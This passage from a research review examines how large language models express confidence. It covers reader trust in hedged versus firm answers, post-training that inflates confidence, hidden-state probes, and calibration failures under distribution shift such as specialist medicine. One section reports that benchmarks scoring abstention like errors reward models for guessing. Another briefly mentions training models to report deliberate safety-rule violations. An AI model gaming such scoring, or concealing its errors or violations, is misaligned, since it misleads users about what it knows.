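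Matched style let through six errors that the reader would otherwise have caught, but the reader is still better off. More information can't make someone worse off on average if they know the odds and the stakes. But if an undetected error should count as 15 and the reader counts it as 5, the total under matched style is 40 + 90 = 130, and the single style would have been better. The same can happen if the reader is wrong about the odds, as may be the case on unfamiliar questions.

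### The choice of comparison and of reader

The comparison above used a reader who knew the model's record, and many readers don't. Li and Steyvers use a formula that covers both kinds. If an AI reports confidence $c$, the reader's belief $v$ that it is right follows

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the reader's general trust in the AI and $w$ is the weight they give to its confidence. A reader who takes the AI's confidence at face value has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$, so $v = c$. A reader who learns from experience adjusts both after each answer turns out right or wrong. If the AI's confidence turns out not to predict whether its answers are right, $w$ should fall to 0 and the reader should rely on the AI's overall accuracy.

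Participants started with an estimated average $b$ of 0.60 and $w$ of 0.69. Someone with those values would put the chance that an AI was right at 0.65 when it reported 0.50, and at 0.89 when it reported 0.90. New readers therefore take high reported confidence almost at face value, although individuals varied a lot. Applying this to hedges and tone is an extrapolation, because the experiment showed people percentages.

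There are at least three styles that matched style might replace. A uniformly confident default makes every answer sound as sure as the 60 confident ones, and uniform hedging makes every answer sound as doubtful as the 40 hedged ones. A neutral style gives no sign of confidence, so suppose that it leaves both kinds of reader at the overall accuracy of 0.70. For the same 100 answers, switching to matched style would change belief as follows:

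| Style replaced | Face-value reader, six confident errors | Face-value reader, all 30 errors | Learning reader, six confident errors | Learning reader, all 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly confident default | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| Neutral style | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| Uniform hedging | 0.40 → 0.90 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.70 → 0.50 |

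Switching from a uniformly confident default to matched style does not deepen a face-value reader's trust in wrong answers. The reader already believed the six confident errors with 0.90 confidence, and the other 24 errors now come with a warning. If the default sounded completely certain, the reader's belief in even those six would fall.

The objection is much stronger when matched style is compared with uniform hedging. A face-value reader's belief in the six errors more than doubles, and average belief in all the wrong answers rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The guarantee from Bayes' rule doesn't apply here, because this reader was underestimating the model under uniform hedging. But belief in the right answers rises by more, from 0.40 to 0.79, so uniform hedging also makes the reader doubt much that is true. With the checking costs used above, this reader's cost would be 150 under the confident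 default, 100 under uniform hedging and 70 under matched style.

All three alternatives have the same effect on a learning reader. Their styles never vary, so they give no information about individual answers, and the reader learns to ignore style and believe every answer at 0.70. Amplification on the six confident errors is then 0.20, whichever style came before.

Of the three alternatives, current models are closest to the confident default. *MetaFaith* found that models without special instructions often did not hedge at all and sounded almost completely certain even when their internal confidence was low. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found some hedging, but it was a weak guide to which answers were wrong. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the wording separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. About 60% of unhedged answers were right, compared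 with roughly 56% of all answers, so the absence of a hedge would tell a reader very little. The study classed just 2.1% of wrong answers as assertive and put most of the rest in a middle category, so "uniformly plain" may describe these models better than "uniformly confident".

The difference may not matter much to readers, since people tend to hear a plain statement as confident. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, participants who saw only the AI's ordinary messages rated its apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100. They accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its correct ones. A neutral style may therefore be hard to write, and removing the hedges from an answer could make it sound confident.

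It is also unclear how many people are learning readers. Jones and colleagues found that people who got feedback followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the wrong model 48% of the time and the right one 38% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of participants recognised an AI's overconfidence. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right, so many of them probably still take its confidence close to face value. Switching from today's default to matched style should do little to amplify these users' trust in wrong answers. The people most exposed to that effect are those who have learned to doubt a chatbot's confident tone and would now have a reason to stop doubting it.

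A reader who learns from everyday use arrives at the belief of 0.90 only if they eventually discover all six confident errors. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that confident wrong answers reduce trust more than hesitant right ones. But a reader who has no reason to check confident answers will miss some of the errors, and missed errors don't reduce trust. If three of the six go unnoticed, the confident answers appear to be right 57 times out of 60, and the reader settles at 0.95. The reader can thus become overconfident even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

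Actual readers may not follow either pattern. When hedges in the puzzle study followed the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of unhedged errors rose only slightly. The model's uncertainty identified mistakes no better than chance on those turns, so readers could learn almost nothing from the hedges. In another condition, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. Participants accepted 37% of the unhedged errors, compared with 51% when no message was hedged, and rated the messages containing those errors as less confident. An ideal reader who knew how the hedges were assigned would have trusted the unhedged moves more. The hedges may have made participants warier of the AI altogether.

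## Why models are sometimes confident and wrong

Real models make confident errors, like the six in the hundred-answer example, for several reasons. A model may never have learned a fact, or may have learned it wrong. It may have picked up a common misconception from people's writing. Or it may be able to give the right answer but give a wrong one because of the wording of the request.

A model can be unsure when it lacks knowledge. For example, if it has never read which station first showed a television series, it could spread its probability over several stations, and its samples would then disagree. But *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models and found that confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month.

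A shared misconception is harder to detect. If most of the text that mentions both the Great Wall of China and the Moon says the wall is visible from the Moon, a model that has learned this text well will repeat the claim in nearly every sample, so token probabilities and agreement between samples will both be high. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) studied a related kind of falsehood, which comes from a strong association between a subject and a wrong answer. Corrupting a model's hidden states layer by layer showed that the components it needs to produce correct facts are also crucial for producing these falsehoods. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, not whether it is true.

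### Errors on questions the model can answer

Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for these errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), testing small open Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

A model counted as knowing an answer only if it got the question right consistently, with an exact match to the reference answer. It answered the question six times after seeing three worked examples, once by always choosing the most probable next token and five times by random sampling.

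They then asked the same questions after a different opening. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, Alice and Bob take a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. If the model now gave a wrong answer to a question it knew the answer to, they counted it as an error despite knowledge. They discarded near misses, such as synonyms of the correct answer, which removed 10% to 45% of the candidates.

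They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. To decide what counted as certain, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big( \#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with certainty} < t\} \Big)$$

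The confidence threshold was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than the natural proportions would have. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. For Mistral-7B with the child's prompt, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about a fifth of the errors exceeded it.

These confident errors were not random, because they recurred on the same questions under both openings more often than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions with a confident error under at least one opening had one under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

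A common way to reduce hallucinations is to withhold answers whose certainty is below a threshold. This misses errors the model makes with certainty above the threshold. A higher threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also withhold more correct answers, because the models were unsure of many answers they got right. Of the methods Simhi and colleagues tested, the one based on agreement between samples missed the most errors.

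### Sorting errors by certainty and knowledge

The follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts hallucinations by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model doesn't know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

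A model whose wording matches its certainty would hedge errors it is unsure about and firmly state those it is sure about, whether or not it has the knowledge to answer correctly. The remedies still depend on that knowledge. Adding more might prevent an uninformed guess, but a model with certainty misalignment already has the knowledge it needs.

The prompts in this study were more ordinary. Some resembled real requests for help, and others asked for accuracy. When asked for Greenland's national animal, Llama-3.1-8B first answered "polar bear". When then told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox".

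Depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, models gave wrong answers to 3% to 14% of the questions they knew the answers to, and they were certain of 9% to 43% of those wrong answers. Certain errors are therefore a much smaller share of all known questions. For Mistral-7B with the realistic prompts, they made up roughly 1% of the known questions in TriviaQA (4.9% × 17.6%) and 4% in Natural Questions (9.2% × 39.6%).

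Errors where the model lacks the answer are far more common. Mistral-7B failed all six attempts on 32% of the TriviaQA questions, while its errors on known questions came to about 3% of the whole set. Because of certainty misalignment, a better-informed model would still make some confident errors, but the misalignment probably accounts for a minority of confident errors.

Answering a question correctly six times may not show that the model knows the answer. The knowledge test also gave the model three worked examples, while the later prompts gave only one, so having fewer examples may have caused some of the failures. The team checked its classification by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states to push them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the facts it needs. On TriviaQA,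 it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both kinds uncorrected.

### What average calibration leaves in place

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, as in the hundred-answer example, and no one can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

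The average can also hide where the errors are. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 0.90 confidence and gets 900 right. It might have got 776 of 800 history questions right and 124 of 200 questions about drug doses. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but 38% of its answers about doses are wrong, and they sound as sure as its answers about history.

A model can remove errors without losing correct answers only if it can tell the two apart, an ability called discrimination. Yona and colleagues argue that current models don't discriminate well enough. They report AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, including an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

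In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, including those the model declines, meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The model would then answer only 410 of every 1,000 questions, and 12% of those answers would still be wrong. The simulation's distributions imply that getting errors down to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers.

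The better a method separates correct answers from wrong ones, the fewer correct answers have to be discarded. Meeting the original target with an AUROC of 0.85 would mean discarding about 28% of the correct answers, and keeping that loss below 5% would require an AUROC of at least 0.95. Yona and colleagues found no method that comes close to this on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

Training can make a model report its deliberate violations of safety rules, but this doesn't carry over to hallucinations. One proposed explanation is that a model cannot report an error that it doesn't internally represent as one. Longer reasoning has not solved the problem either. In several studies, it made models hallucinate more and abstain less, although other studies found that reasoning models express their confidence better.

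### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers could let models say "I don't know" more often, but the usual benchmarks discourage it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing, so a model with any chance of being right gets a higher average score by guessing.

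A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right beats abstaining only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer above 0.50, and with a penalty of 3 points, above 0.75.

Results from SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 benchmark of short factual questions, fit this account. In a comparison by Yona and colleagues, most leading models of the time rarely declined to answer and made many errors. Models that declined more often were more reliable when they did answer, but gave fewer correct answers in total. No model in the comparison was both highly accurate and highly reliable.

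Guesses become confident errors only if something also raises the model's internal confidence in them. When a model's wording matches its confidence, a model that guesses with 0.2 confidence would hedge heavily, which would warn readers.

### How post-training raises confidence

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it to act as an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers (instruction tuning) and then on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the standard early reference on how post-training affects confidence, cited in later papers for the finding that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training harms their calibration even when accuracy improves.

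Instruction tuning also worsens calibration in newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU exam questions in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13 on average, and the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns, added another 0.03. ECE rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

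Models in the same study were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. When the same answer was in the assistant's turn rather than the user's, P(True) was 0.16 higher on average, and calibration was worse. P(True) is therefore inflated when a chatbot uses it to check its own answers.

Huang and colleagues counted the errors that models made with near certainty, a number ECE doesn't show. They put about 22,000 trivia questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained models each made between 560 and 2,061.

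Part of this increase comes from the post-trained models making more errors overall and being nearly certain more often. A fairer comparison is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, which follows from the paper's counts:

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share of near-certain answers wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
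| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

When their confidence was 0.95 or more, the base models were right about as often as that confidence implied, but the post-trained models got between one in ten and one in four of these answers wrong.

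When the team sampled the post-trained models repeatedly, the models gave the same false name again in 68% of the near-certain errors, so sampling would not have caught most of them. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for post-trained ones, which is no better than chance. The 0.51 is far below the values Yona and colleagues collected, some of which come from chat models, so the result may not hold beyond these models and questions.

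Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat template, but their counts support this less clearly. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 near-certain errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the template and 108 after post-training without it. About 15% of the increase therefore remained without the template, compared with about a third for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. Some counts also differ between parts of the paper. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B has 1,768 near-certain errors in one comparison and 924 in another. The effect is in the same direction throughout and agrees with the MMLU results, but it remains uncertain how much of it comes from the weights and how much from the template.

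One proposed mechanism involves direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on preferences. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Let $m$ be how much training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities. For one pair, the loss and its slope are

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope is negative for every finite $m$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The pressure does weaken: $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.018 once $\beta m$ reaches 4. But it never stops, even if the model has no knowledge to support either answer.

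In a stress test of direct preference optimization (DPO) on Mistral-7B, near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. But DPO can't be the whole explanation, because it caused no runaway growth in confidence when the team applied it to Qwen3-8B, yet the post-trained version of that model shows the largest relative increase in the table.

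Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on school science questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early on, then rose while accuracy barely improved. The standard loss rewards a model for moving the labelled answer's probability towards 1 on every training example, however unsure the model was at first. In the paper's image classifier, images the model was unsure about early in training ended up with nearly the same confidence as the easy ones. People's preference for assertive answers may also push models towards overconfidence during post-training.

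If a base model's confidence in an answer is 0.6 and post-training raises it to 0.95 without adding any knowledge, a firm answer faithfully expresses the chat model's confidence but misleads readers about what it knows. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They suggest that the base model often best reflects what a model knows, and they list preserving its uncertainty through post-training as an open problem.

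### Whether models encode more truth than they express

Some researchers think a model's hidden states contain more information about its errors than token probabilities and repeated samples show. They train probes, simple classifiers that use the hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. If probes can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better than the usual confidence measures do, poor discrimination is a limit of those measures rather than of the models.

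*Inside-Out* (2025) offers the most direct evidence for this view. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its observable outputs. The study collected 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, used a language model to label them right or wrong, and compared how well internal and output-based scores ranked them. The internal scores measured more knowledge in every model, with an average relative gap of 40%. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the same study found cases where a model internally ranked the right answer first but systematically failed to give it.

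The *HACK* experiments also give probes some support. Methods based on certainty did well at detecting hallucinations in general but much worse when the model was certain of its wrong answer, while probes detected these confident errors almost as well as the rest. Oversampling confident errors when training the probe improved results by a further 1% to 5%, though the probe still missed many errors. A probe trained on one kind of prompt worked nearly as well on the others, which suggests that these errors share a cause.

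The main objection is that a probe may detect something other than truth. If hidden states reflect recall, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues, a probe could detect answers the model invents but miss popular falsehoods it recalls. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) adds that much earlier work tested probes on artificial or altered statements instead of the models' own answers, and that signals found on one dataset generalise poorly to others.

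Huang and colleagues looked for traces of the right answer inside Mistral-7B when it was nearly certain of a wrong one, and found little. They projected the model's hidden states onto its vocabulary at each layer to see where the right answer ranked. It came first in only about 4% of these errors and fell below fiftieth place in more than 35%. Separate probes also found no sign that the right answer was hidden in the model. Still, a word in the top fifty of a vocabulary of tens of thousands isn't wholly absent, and a probe could detect that the given answer is doubtful without recovering the right one.

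The two sides are partly studying different errors. A probe has much more to detect when the model can also produce the right answer, as in the errors on known questions, than when the model has never learned the fact or has learned a falsehood. Yona and colleagues doubt that any single representation of truth covers the whole range of obscure facts, though they think the search for one is worthwhile. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests probes on financial questions, notes that little large-scale work on modern instruction-tuned models has compared probes with methods that need little enough compute to deploy.

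The outcome matters for matched style because a developer could base an answer's wording on a probe's score. A good probe could detect an "honest mistake" that repeated sampling would miss, and the model's answer could then be hedged. The developer could rely on such hedges only for questions on which the probe had been shown to work, because a probe that fails on a new subject could leave the model's errors sounding just as firm.

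## What happens to confidence on unfamiliar questions

A developer can check a model's confidence only on questions with known answers, and users then ask different ones. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Calibration may not survive it, because calibration describes a model together with a set of questions. For a confidence level $c$ and a set of questions $D$, it requires

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{question from } D) = c$$

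Changing $D$ can change the left-hand side even if the model stays the same.

One method compared in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) apparently left a 30-billion-parameter model giving almost the same confidence on every question. On mathematics problems like those it had trained on, the model got 83% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it got 5% right, with an ECE of 0.756, which means its average confidence was still at least 0.70.

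A correction fitted to one set of questions can fail in the same way. The standard one, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ by a number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's score for each option by a temperature $\tau$ before converting the scores to probabilities. With two options scored 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.73 at $\tau = 2$. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a version of Llama-3.1 answering multiple-choice exam questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.178 without correction and 0.022 with a temperature fitted on similar questions. With a temperature fitted on general question-answering data, it was 0.251, worse than with no correction. Using general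 data to fit the temperature also increased the error for one other model, but reduced it for the remaining two.

### Three ways confidence can fail

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.5. It is calibrated on familiar questions, where it gets 70 right. On unfamiliar questions it gets only 40 right, but its confidence doesn't change. How much damage this does depends on which answers go wrong:

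| Questions | Right among 50 answers at 0.9 | Right among 50 answers at 0.5 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 45 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliar, ranking holds | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar, ranking lost | 20 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar, ranking reversed | 10 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

If more confident answers are still more likely to be correct, subtracting 0.3 from every confidence score would repair the calibration. If that ranking is lost, confidence doesn't help identify which answers to doubt. If it reverses, the answers that sound most confident are the least likely to be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30 whether the ranking holds or is lost, so readers can't tell from ECE alone whether the confidence scores are repairable or useless.

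### From mathematics to trivia

Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the confidence a model states. The model gives one estimate before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. It attempts each problem several times, and training scores the two estimates as

$$R_{\text{before}} = 1 - (p_{\text{before}} - \hat{p})^2, \qquad R_{\text{after}} = 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2$$

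where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeeded and $c$ is 1 if this particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Correct answers also earn a reward, since a model could otherwise score well by being wrong with low confidence.

The training set was 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The team then tested the models, without further adjustment, on TriviaQA, on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These are the results for the confidence stated after answering:

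| Questions | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B model | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On TriviaQA, the smaller model's calibration error tripled, but its confidence ranked its answers as well as before. On GPQA, that ranking became much weaker, while the larger model kept most of its ranking ability and nearly all of its calibration.

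Both were worse on SimpleQA. Even so, the 7B model's ECE of 0.296 at 5% accuracy means that its average confidence was at most 0.35. The same model trained only to answer correctly had an ECE of 0.789, so its average confidence was at least 0.74. Much of the training's effect therefore carried over, although 0.35 is still far too high for a model that is right 5% of the time.

Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped, so that the early estimate had to match the single answer and the later one had to match the success rate. The swapped 7B model had a slightly lower calibration error (ECE) than the original on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028), but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). A developer who looked only at calibration error on mathematics would have picked the version that transfers worse.

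### Agreement across languages and subjects

That training requires questions with known answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) avoids this requirement by fitting confidence to how often the model agrees with itself. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the method records 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. A single record is weak evidence about its question, but the average over many questions shows how often the model repeats an answer at a given score. In use, the model answers only once, and a fitted curve converts that answer's score into a predicted rate of agreement.

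The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which has two limits. Let $C$ be the reported confidence, $S$ the true rate of agreement, and $Z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\left|E[Z \mid C] - C\right| \le \left|E[S \mid C] - C\right| + \left|E[Z - S \mid C]\right|$$

The left-hand side is the error that matters to a reader. The guarantee ensures that the error in predicting agreement shrinks as the calibration set grows, but only if users' questions come from the same distribution as that set. For any question, familiar or not, the guarantee doesn't cover the remaining term, which is the gap between agreement and correctness.

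Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models under three kinds of shift: between groups of languages, between two sets of mathematics problems and between three sets of factual questions. The average ECE was:

| Source of confidence | Languages | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, fitted to agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
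| Score learned from hidden states, fitted to agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

When calibration and test questions matched, fitting token probabilities to agreement gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 on mathematics. Moving the fitted curve to the other set of problems raised the error to 0.140, which was worse than leaving the probabilities unadjusted. The learned score did better under every shift, though its error on mathematics also rose, roughly doubling from 0.046 to 0.095.

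Direct sampling did best, and the shift hardly affected it because it doesn't use a curve fitted to one set of questions that might not fit another. But drawing 100 samples per question takes too much computation for most uses. Sampling also can't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit.

### Specialist medical questions

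*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that kind of failure in medicine. The study tested whether a model's confidence could be used to decide when it should look something up in medical texts. Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three sets, with and without the texts. The study measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options.

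| Questions | Accuracy without texts | AUROC of confidence | Change in accuracy with texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 0.781 | +2.4 points |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 0.891 | −1.4 points |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 0.506 | +11.2 points |

The model's confidence was informative where the texts made little difference and uninformative where they helped most.

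On a subset of 200 specialist questions, the team compared five measures of confidence. Agreement between five samples had an AUROC of 0.522, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. The other four, including confidence stated in words, scored about 0.39, which would mean that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the model got only about 30 of the 200 questions right, which puts 0.39 roughly two standard errors below chance. The paper also gives different figures for the same confidence measure on specialist questions: 0.39, 0.45 and, in the table, 0.506. The evidence that confidence carried almost no information is much stronger than the evidence that it was reversed.

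Recalibration cannot fix this because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it at 0.506, and reversing the order gives 1 − 0.506 = 0.494. The best correction that She et al. tried reached 0.507.

Three of five newer and much larger models showed the same pattern when asked to state their confidence. AUROC fell from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614 on the specialist questions for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.842 to 0.538 for GLM-5.1, and from 0.815 to 0.532 for MiniMax-M2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.408 on the specialist questions, another possible reversal, but its confidence had been nearly uninformative on the exam as well (0.542). Kimi-K2.6 was close to chance on all three sets. The exam figures are rough because these models made only 8 to 26 errors each on 200 questions.

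The paper suggests that the models' confidence reflects familiarity with general medicine, which is a poor guide to how well they reason about specialist questions. These questions also have ten options each, which gives the models more plausible wrong answers to choose from. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

### Rewording the prompt

Shift can also come from how people phrase a request. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. They kept each question fixed and reworded the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured how much confidence varied when the answer's meaning stayed the same. On the two datasets they report most fully, the average standard deviation was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the method.

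Small changes in wording have little effect on confidence, but larger ones can affect it a great deal, as Kim and Kang found when they changed the text before a fixed answer. The format in which models are asked to state their confidence also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence models stated as a whole number from 0 to 100 with the confidence they stated in another format. The correlation was 0.126, far below the study's minimum of 0.60 for a stable measure.

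Xia and colleagues found a bigger problem when they changed the answer. On science questions, confidence stated in words differed by only 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases of one answer, and on questions about obscure entities by only 0.07 more. The largest extra difference was 0.21 on the science questions, for a probe that reads hidden states, and 0.25 on the obscure entities, for P(True).

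The usual measures, ECE and AUROC, can look good even when a confidence estimate ignores the answer. In a simulation, the same team built an estimator that used the difficulty of each question but not the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it would assign the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If real estimates work partly like this, a hard question that resembles an easy one will get high confidence whatever the model answers.

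### What the reader sees

In the invented example with 100 answers, a matched style would make 50 answers sound firm and 50 sound hedged in every row of the table. The prose would be just as fluent on unfamiliar questions, and even counting the hedges would not show that they had stopped marking the answers more likely to be wrong. Readers get some warning if average confidence falls, as it did for the CALIBER models on SimpleQA, because more answers will carry hedges. A loss of ranking alone gives them no warning, so readers who have learned to trust firm answers on familiar questions will probably go on trusting them.

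The same hedge can also mean different things on different subjects. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, recorded how often seven models were right when they used each hedge, then used those rates to predict accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was 8.2% within a dataset and 17.7% across datasets. GPT-4o's error rose from 8.6% to 11.8%, while the much smaller Mistral-7B's rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. The accuracy behind a hedge tended to follow the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (an average correlation of 0.76), so a model that says "fairly certain" is usually less likely to be right on a hard subject than on an easy one.

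Whether a model hedges seems to be a fairly stable sign of its internal confidence across datasets, but which hedge it uses does not. Liu and Cohan ranked hedges by the internal confidence behind them and checked whether the order stayed the same across datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 when they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options, and 0.27 when they left it out. Most of the other models for which they report this comparison also showed a clear drop. Even a stable sign of internal confidence is no help on questions where that confidence is no longer related to accuracy.

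### What holds up best

Training a model to be less sure can work better on unfamiliar questions than correcting its confidence afterwards. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly while adjusting the training loss so that their probabilities spread more widely on held-out questions. After the models were trained on general data, their expected calibration error (ECE) on exam questions fell from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama-3.1 and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral-7B. However, Mistral-7B's accuracy also fell by 8 percentage points, and both models' results varied noticeably between training runs. When training and test questions matched, temperature scaling gave Llama-3.1 a much lower ECE than this method did (0.022 against 0.175). Jin and colleagues' method also depends on the model being overconfident to begin with.

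Xie and colleagues report that their own training method kept Llama3-8B well calibrated when they fine-tuned it on easy school science and tested it on harder science and common-sense questions. On the much larger shift from licensing exams to specialist medicine, every confidence measure that She and colleagues compared on Qwen2.5-32B failed.

She and colleagues recommend looking things up every time for subjects where nobody has checked a model's confidence. This raised accuracy on the specialist questions from 14.8% to 26.0%, and no rule based on the model's confidence did better. Developers would still need to recognise such subjects, but that may be easier than recognising errors. A simple classifier could separate the specialist questions from the exam questions, although no method the team tried could identify which specialist answers were wrong. A chatbot could use such a classifier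 to warn that a question lies outside the subjects on which its confidence has been checked, but the team did not test this warning on readers.

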